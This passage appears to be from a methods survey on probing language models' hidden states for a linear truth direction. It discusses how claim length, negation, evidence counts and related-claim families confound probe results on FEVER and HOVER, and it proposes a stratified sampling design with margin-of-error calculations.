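Marks and Tegmark have perhaps the best evidence in favor. Their directions transferred between statements with almost no words in common, and adding them to hidden states changed the model's answers. Poulis and colleagues found similar transfer between topics. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, including negated ones.

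*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation of why a model would develop such a direction. The researchers trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. After one false statement, the next is more likely to be false, so keeping track of truth helps the model predict the text. The model first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported the same pattern.

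Probes trained on one dataset often fail on another, and the direction they find changes with the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the task. Successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a direction can change a model's answers without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark computed a mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts, and it still scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 accept false statements about Spanish words. Truth and probability are closely correlated for those statements.

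Ravfogel and colleagues' account also leaves open the possibility that a model trained to predict text tracks whether a passage comes from a reliable source rather than whether its statements are true. The two would usually, but not always, match.

In the middle layers of many models, one direction seems to separate true from false short statements about well-known facts, even across subjects and when the statements are negated. There is little evidence that the same direction works for statements that need several steps of reasoning, or that it stays the same when the prompt changes.

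Most FEVER claims are within that limited range, so a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's uniform sets has a fair chance of working on them. A score close to Aiersilan's 0.955 on FEVER claims would be good evidence of a shared direction, because the probe couldn't have learned FEVER's giveaway phrases. A score nearer 0.70 would suggest that much of the 0.955 came from patterns specific to FEVER, or that the model represents facts about films and footballers along different directions from facts about cities.

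## Sorting claims by length and structure

A single accuracy figure for FEVER averages over very different sentences. "Estonia is a country" has four words, while another SUPPORTED claim, about which airliner crossed the Atlantic most often in the 1990s, has 20. If a probe does well on one kind and badly on the other, the average hides the difference. And if true claims tend to be longer or shorter than false ones, a probe can beat chance from length alone. Sorting the claims by length and structure helps with both problems, but each result is then based on fewer claims.

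### Filtering, stratifying and reporting by group

Filtering means removing claims outside a chosen range. Bronzini and colleagues dropped the NEI claims, kept claims of 35 to 120 characters, and drew 1,000 of these at random. When they compared layers, they narrowed the range to the middle half of claims by length. They say only that they wanted claims neither too short nor too long.

The filter barely affected the mix of labels. SUPPORTED claims make up 72.6% of the sample, compared with 73% of FEVER's training claims when NEI claims are excluded. But the filter can still change which kinds of claims remain. Of two example claims in the annotators' guidelines, it would remove "Barack Obama toured the UK" (27 characters, counting the full stop) but keep its negation, "Obama has never been to the UK before" (38 characters).

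In *HGOT* (2024), Fang, Thomas and Zhu used stratified sampling, grouping FEVER claims by length and drawing a set number from each group. They used these claims to test a fact-checking method that breaks a claim into smaller questions and searches the web for each. They called the longest 1.5% of FEVER claims "long" and the shortest 1.5% "short", and tested gpt-3.5-turbo on 113 long, 150 medium and 150 short claims.

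The reported token counts probably include about 18 tokens of other text, such as a prompt. Short claims are listed at 21 to 23 tokens and the median is 27, although FEVER's claims average 9.4. Subtracting the extra tokens gives 3 to 5 for short claims and at least 20 for long ones, which fits the printed examples.

The last column below weights the three groups by their approximate shares of FEVER (1.5%, 97% and 1.5%) instead of by the number of claims tested.

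| Method | Long | Medium | Short | Published overall | Weighted as in FEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 43.4% | 54.0% | 64.0% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| One search, then answer | 46.9% | 59.3% | 66.0% | 58.4% | 59.2% |
| HGOT, balanced examples in the prompt | 54.0% | 57.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 57.5% |
| HGOT, most similar examples in the prompt | 54.9% | 61.3% | 64.0% | 60.5% | 61.3% |

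The method with the best published overall score drops to third place when medium claims are weighted by their share of FEVER. Its lead came from the short claims, which are rare in FEVER. The new order isn't reliable either, because it depends almost entirely on scores for 150 medium claims, each with a margin of error of about 8 points. A stratified sample is good for comparing groups, but calculating an overall score from it requires reweighting and enough ordinary claims.

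The third approach is to test an ordinary sample and report a score for each group. In *CFEVER*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this with a Chinese dataset of 30,012 claims modeled on FEVER. They divided the test claims into five groups by number of characters. Both fact-checking systems they tested did best on claims of 31 to 40 characters. The simple baseline did worse above 51 characters, while BEVERS, a stronger system developed for FEVER, remained stable.

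These cutoffs don't carry over to English. One of the Chinese claims has about 23 characters, but its translation, "Nick Berg traveled to the Middle East in 2004 looking for business opportunities", has 81 with its full stop. Only the translation would pass Bronzini and colleagues' filter. For research on hidden states, the most useful measure of length is the number of tokens the studied model splits the claim into, since each token produces one hidden state at each layer.

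### How hidden states reveal length

A sentence's length can be predicted from the vector that represents it, even when nobody designed the vector to record length. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) trained classifiers to predict from its vector which of eight length ranges a Wikipedia sentence fell into. Always choosing the most common range would score 20%.

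When a sentence's vector was the average of its word vectors, the classifiers scored 45% to 65%. This surprised Adi and colleagues, because dividing by the number of words would seem to remove information about length. When they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, accuracy fell only slightly, so the classifiers weren't mainly relying on words typical of long sentences.

The explanation is that the average vector gets smaller as a sentence gets longer. Suppose each word's vector has *d* numbers, which vary independently around zero with variance σ². For *n* words, the typical sizes are:

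size of the sum ≈ σ√(*nd*)

size of the average ≈ σ√(*d*/*n*)

If word vectors share no common component, going from 4 words to 16 doubles the size of their sum and halves the size of their average. In practice, word vectors often do share one. The sum then grows faster, almost in proportion to the number of words, and the average stops shrinking once it is close to the common component.

| Vector used for the claim | Effect of a longer claim |
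| --- | --- |
| Sum of token states | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Average of token states | Shrinks at first, then levels off |
| State of the last token | No fixed rule, but the model can record length in it |

The last-token state may also encode length, even though it involves no sum. Adi and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a single running state. Its final state revealed the length range 82% to 87% of the time. However, they had trained this network to reproduce the sentence, and keeping track of length helps with that task. Length is less useful for language modeling, though it could still help predict when a sentence will end.

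Predicting length later became a standard test of sentence representations. It is one of ten tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. Sahak, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) used it on BERT and RoBERTa in *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects*. Further training on a sentiment dataset lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for BERT and 7.1 for RoBERTa, while two inference datasets had no clear effect.

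A FEVER study should therefore measure this for its own model and layer. The standard test is also too coarse, because its first two ranges, 5 to 8 words and 9 to 12 words, probably cover most FEVER claims.

Length could also have affected Bronzini and colleagues' translations of hidden states into facts, because their method sums the states of a claim's nouns and verbs. A claim with eight of these words gives a larger vector than a claim with four. Each layer of Llama 2 rescales its input before using it and then adds its output to the original vector, so a layer changes a larger vector proportionally less. The decoded facts might then differ between short and long claims for reasons unrelated to the factual information the model encodes. Restricting the layer comparison to mid-length claims limits this problem, but scaling every sum to the same size would control for it more directly.

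Using the last token alone wasn't a good alternative for Bronzini and colleagues' method. They report that it produced information about just one word, and that punctuation tokens produced meaningless text.

### A probe that reads only length

In a hypothetical test set of 100 supported and 100 refuted claims, 60 of the supported claims are long, compared with 40 of the refuted ones.

| | Supported | Refuted |
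| --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 60 | 40 |
| Short | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a test set has 100 supported and 100 refuted claims, and 60 of the supported claims and 40 of the refuted ones are long. A probe that has learned only length, and labels long claims true and short claims false, gets 60 claims of each kind right, for an accuracy of 60%. In general, if the labels are balanced and a share *a* of supported claims and a share *b* of refuted claims are long, the probe's accuracy is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2.

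Reporting plain accuracy for each length group doesn't reveal the problem. The probe labels every long claim true and every short claim false, and it is right 60% of the time in each group. A reader might take this as evidence that the probe works equally well at both lengths.

Balancing the labels within each group reveals whether a probe is simply giving every claim in a group the same label. If the researcher draws 40 supported and 40 refuted claims from each group, such a probe gets exactly half right in both. Reporting balanced accuracy also gives it a score of 50%, without discarding any claims.

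Length can still be confounded with the label within a wide group. If the long group runs from 12 tokens to 40, its supported claims may be longer than its refuted ones. The easiest check is to rank the claims in each group by length alone and calculate the AUROC. A value near 0.5 means that ranking by length doesn't separate the labels. If the value is far from 0.5 in either direction, the groups should be narrower.

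*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of claims with each label in its multi-hop dataset, broken down by number of hops, meaning the number of Wikipedia articles needed to settle a claim. Claims with more hops are also longer.

| Hops | Average length in tokens | Share supported, training | Share supported, development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19.0 | 72% | 46% |
| 3 | 24.2 | 54% | 53% |
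| 4 | 31.6 | 41% | 49% |

A classifier that labels every two-hop claim supported and every other claim unsupported would have a balanced accuracy of 61.6% on the training set, but only 47.9% on the development set. A probe trained on HOVER could learn length as a shortcut and then fail on the development claims, even if the hidden states contain better information. Balancing the labels by length therefore matters in the training data as well as the test data.

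Balancing the labels overall doesn't ensure that they're balanced among claims of similar length. In *The Energy of Falsehood*, Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026) tested detectors of false statements on 500 supported and 500 refuted FEVER claims without controlling for length. Length may not have affected their results, but comparing the lengths of the two sets of claims would show whether it could have.

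Claims with different FEVER labels may differ somewhat in length, because annotators often add words when they negate a claim or make it more specific. If a study reports the median claim length for each label, readers can judge how much this might affect its results.

### Sorting by negation and mutation

Negated claims are worth grouping separately, because a probe can treat them quite differently from affirmative ones. Claims with phrases such as "failed to" and "yet to" are worth putting in a third group, because a search for "not" and "never" misses them.

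Few negated claims are labeled SUPPORTED, which limits how many negated claims a balanced sample can include. Later datasets were designed to weaken the link between negation and false claims. Jiang and colleagues included negated claims only among HOVER's two-hop claims and chose them so that 60% contained no explicit negation word. Annotators for EX-FEVER (2023), another multi-hop dataset, were told to negate claims only if necessary and to prefer replacing a name or reversing a comparison, such as changing "smaller" to "larger".

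FEVER's standard release doesn't record mutation types, but a researcher can infer many of them from the pairs of claims and original facts that Thorne and Vlachos released. If only a name or number differs, the annotator probably made a substitution. If the altered claim adds a phrase to the original, it is probably more specific. Paraphrases and generalizations are harder to recognize automatically, so a person would need to read them.

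Mutation type is also linked to length. In the guidelines' examples for the Obama claim, substituting France for the UK adds a single character, while the paraphrase more than doubles the length. A difference between mutation types may therefore partly reflect length, and a difference between short and long claims may partly reflect mutation type.

### Counting evidence

Researchers can also sort FEVER's SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims by their recorded evidence. The total number of recorded sentences is a poor measure of difficulty because it can include more sentences than a claim needs. The size of the smallest complete set of evidence is a better measure. Thorne and colleagues found more than one suitable sentence for 31.75% of claims, nearly twice the share that needed several sentences combined.

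Lin and colleagues report accuracy by both the number of evidence sentences and the number of pages these come from.

| Evidence | Share of claims | Accuracy, simple baseline | Accuracy, BEVERS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 sentence | 61.75% | 64.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 sentences | 26.40% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| 3 sentences | 10.15% | 65.5% | 80.3% |
| 4 or more sentences | 1.70% | 61.8% | 55.9% |
| 1 page | 89.45% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
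| 2 pages | 9.35% | 55.1% | 63.1% |
| 3 or more pages | 1.20% | 50.0% | 58.3% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the number of evidence pages rises, but not as the number of evidence sentences does. Lin and colleagues suggest that claims with one evidence sentence are usually short and contain less information. Another likely reason is that annotators were encouraged to find as many sentences as possible, so for some claims with three sentences, each sentence may be enough to verify the claim on its own. The smallest groups are too small to interpret with much confidence. The 55.9% for BEVERS, for example, is 19 correct answers out of 34.

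Page counts are a better guide to multi-hop claims, but they measure how Wikipedia arranges facts rather than how a model represents them. The claim about Nick Berg needs a second page to establish that Iraq is in the Middle East. Lin and colleagues required that page even though they regard the connection as common knowledge. A model trained on many articles that place Berg in the Middle East may not need to combine facts from two pages.

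A researcher who wants to know whether a model combines facts should also test each fact separately. For the Rodney King claim, the researcher would ask which county the riots took place in and which US county has the most people. If the model gets either question wrong, its failure on the full claim isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

### Whether longer claims are more complex

Fang and colleagues say that a FEVER claim's complexity is often proportional to its length, because longer claims usually involve more facts. The 21-point gap between short and long claims for gpt-3.5-turbo on its own gives this some support, and with a margin of error of about 12 points, the gap is probably not due to chance. But they sorted the claims by length alone, so the groups may also differ in their mix of labels, and the gap may arise because the model does worse on the label most common among long claims.

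HOVER's claims gain about 5 to 7 tokens with each hop, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Jiang and colleagues' method directly causes the increase. To add a hop, an annotator replaces a name with a description that requires another article. In one example, the racing driver Patrick Carpentier becomes "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". The description is longer than the name, so adding the hop lengthens the claim.

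Extra hops make the evidence harder for a search system to find. A standard keyword search that returned 100 articles found all the necessary ones for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 15% of four-hop claims. These figures don't measure how hard a claim is to judge from memory.

*EX-FEVER* reports a similar pattern, with averages of 21.6 words for two-hop claims and 30.7 for three-hop claims. Comparing the two datasets also shows why length can't be used as a measure of hops. The average three-hop claim in *EX-FEVER* is six words longer than the average three-hop claim in HOVER and nearly as long as the average four-hop claim there, although the datasets may differ in how words and punctuation are counted.

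Length is at best a rough guide to complexity in FEVER, and exceptions are easy to find. The Rodney King claim has 14 words and needs evidence from two pages, but a single sentence on the aircraft's page could settle the 20-word claim about the transatlantic airliner. Sorting claims by the size of their smallest evidence set is a better way to separate them by complexity.

*EX-FEVER* is better than HOVER for comparing two-hop and three-hop claims without confounding hop count with label. Its annotators wrote a supported, a refuted and an NEI claim from each set of documents, and each label makes up about a third of the claims at both hop counts. However, about half of its three-hop NEI claims have the same text as a supported claim, with one document removed from the evidence. These claims work when a model sees the evidence, but a closed-book test has to exclude them because the same sentence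 would have two labels.

Comparing datasets is less reliable than comparing groups of claims within one dataset. Gautam and colleagues tested a small model that compares each claim with the sentence "This is a true statement". Its AUROC was 0.710 on FEVER and 0.525 on HOVER. They conclude that the model had overfitted to FEVER's simple sentences, but they also describe it as a ready-made classifier, so it was not trained on FEVER and could not have overfitted to it.

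FEVER and HOVER differ in more than the number of hops. HOVER's claims are at least twice as long on average and contain fewer obvious negations, and its unsupported class mixes refuted claims with NEI claims. Comparing FEVER claims of about 20 tokens with two-hop HOVER claims of the same length, with the NEI-like claims removed where possible, would at least rule out length as the explanation.

*Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) avoided part of this problem by testing HOVER's two-hop, three-hop and four-hop claims separately. It used samples of 100 claims with balanced labels, so differences between the hop groups can't come from different mixes of labels, although length still rises with the number of hops.

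### Keeping related claims together

Many FEVER claims fall into groups that rely on overlapping knowledge, such as "India borders 6 countries" and "India has land borders". A researcher who makes a new split should keep all the claims from one Wikipedia page in the same set, as FEVER's official split does.

The copy of FEVER on Hugging Face doesn't list each claim's source page, but the evidence page is usually a good substitute for SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims. NEI claims have no evidence, so they have to be matched to a page by the subject's name.

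Families also matter within a test set, because related claims don't provide fully independent evidence. If a model has learned little about India's borders, it may get every claim about them wrong. Chen and Li therefore grouped their 2,000 FEVER claims into families, putting claims together if they were identical, differed only by a number or negation, were linked by citations, or were near duplicates. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly drew whole families at random instead of single claims and recalculated the results. They acknowledge that claims with similar meanings but different wording may still be in separate families.

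A standard formula for effective sample size divides the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims per family and *r* is the correlation between results within a family. With three claims per family and a correlation of 0.4, the divisor is 1.8, so 68 claims provide about as much information as 38 unrelated ones. FEVER is large enough for most studies to avoid this loss by taking one claim per family.

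Some families are worth keeping together because their claims differ in truth but not in length or structure. For example, only one of "India borders 6 countries" and "India borders 9 countries" is true. A probe that uses only length must give both claims the same answer, so it scores exactly 50% on such pairs without any sorting into groups. The pairs that Thorne and Vlachos released are a good place to look for more.

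### A sample design and its precision

For a closed-book probing study, a reasonable design is:

1. Keep one row per claim and drop the NEI claims. Train on claims from FEVER's training set and test on claims from its development set.
2. Count tokens with the tokenizer of the model being studied. Divide the claims into four length groups at the quartiles, before looking at any results.
3. Draw equal numbers of SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims from each group, for both training and testing, with no more than one claim per family.
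4. Calculate the AUROC of length alone in each test group, and narrow the groups if it is far from 0.5.
5. Mark each claim for negation and for the number of pages in its smallest evidence set, and report these results separately.
6. Report accuracy for each label and length group, with its margin of error. Weight the groups by their shares of FEVER when calculating an overall score.

The cost is precision. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* unrelated claims, the 95% margin of error is about:

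1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Bronzini and colleagues' sample has 274 refuted claims. Splitting them by length into four equal groups leaves about 68 in each, so an accuracy of 70% on one group has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Accuracy on two such groups would have to differ by more than about 15 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

| Claims per label in each length group | Margin at 70% accuracy | Total test claims needed |
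| --- | --- | --- |
| 68 | 11 points | 544 |
| 150 | 7 points | 1,200 |
| 323 | 5 points | 2,584 |
| 833 | 3 points | 6,664 |

FEVER's development set has 3,333 claims for each of the two labels, so a margin of 5 points is possible, though taking only one claim per family may reduce the number available. A margin of 3 points would require almost the whole set, so related claims could not be removed.

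Each further division makes the groups much smaller. Splitting the four length groups by negation and then by single-page or multi-page evidence would produce 16 groups. Even if the 274 refuted claims divided evenly, each group would have only about 17, with a margin of about 22 points. Two length groups are a better choice for a sample of that size, since each would have 137 refuted claims and a margin of about 8 points.
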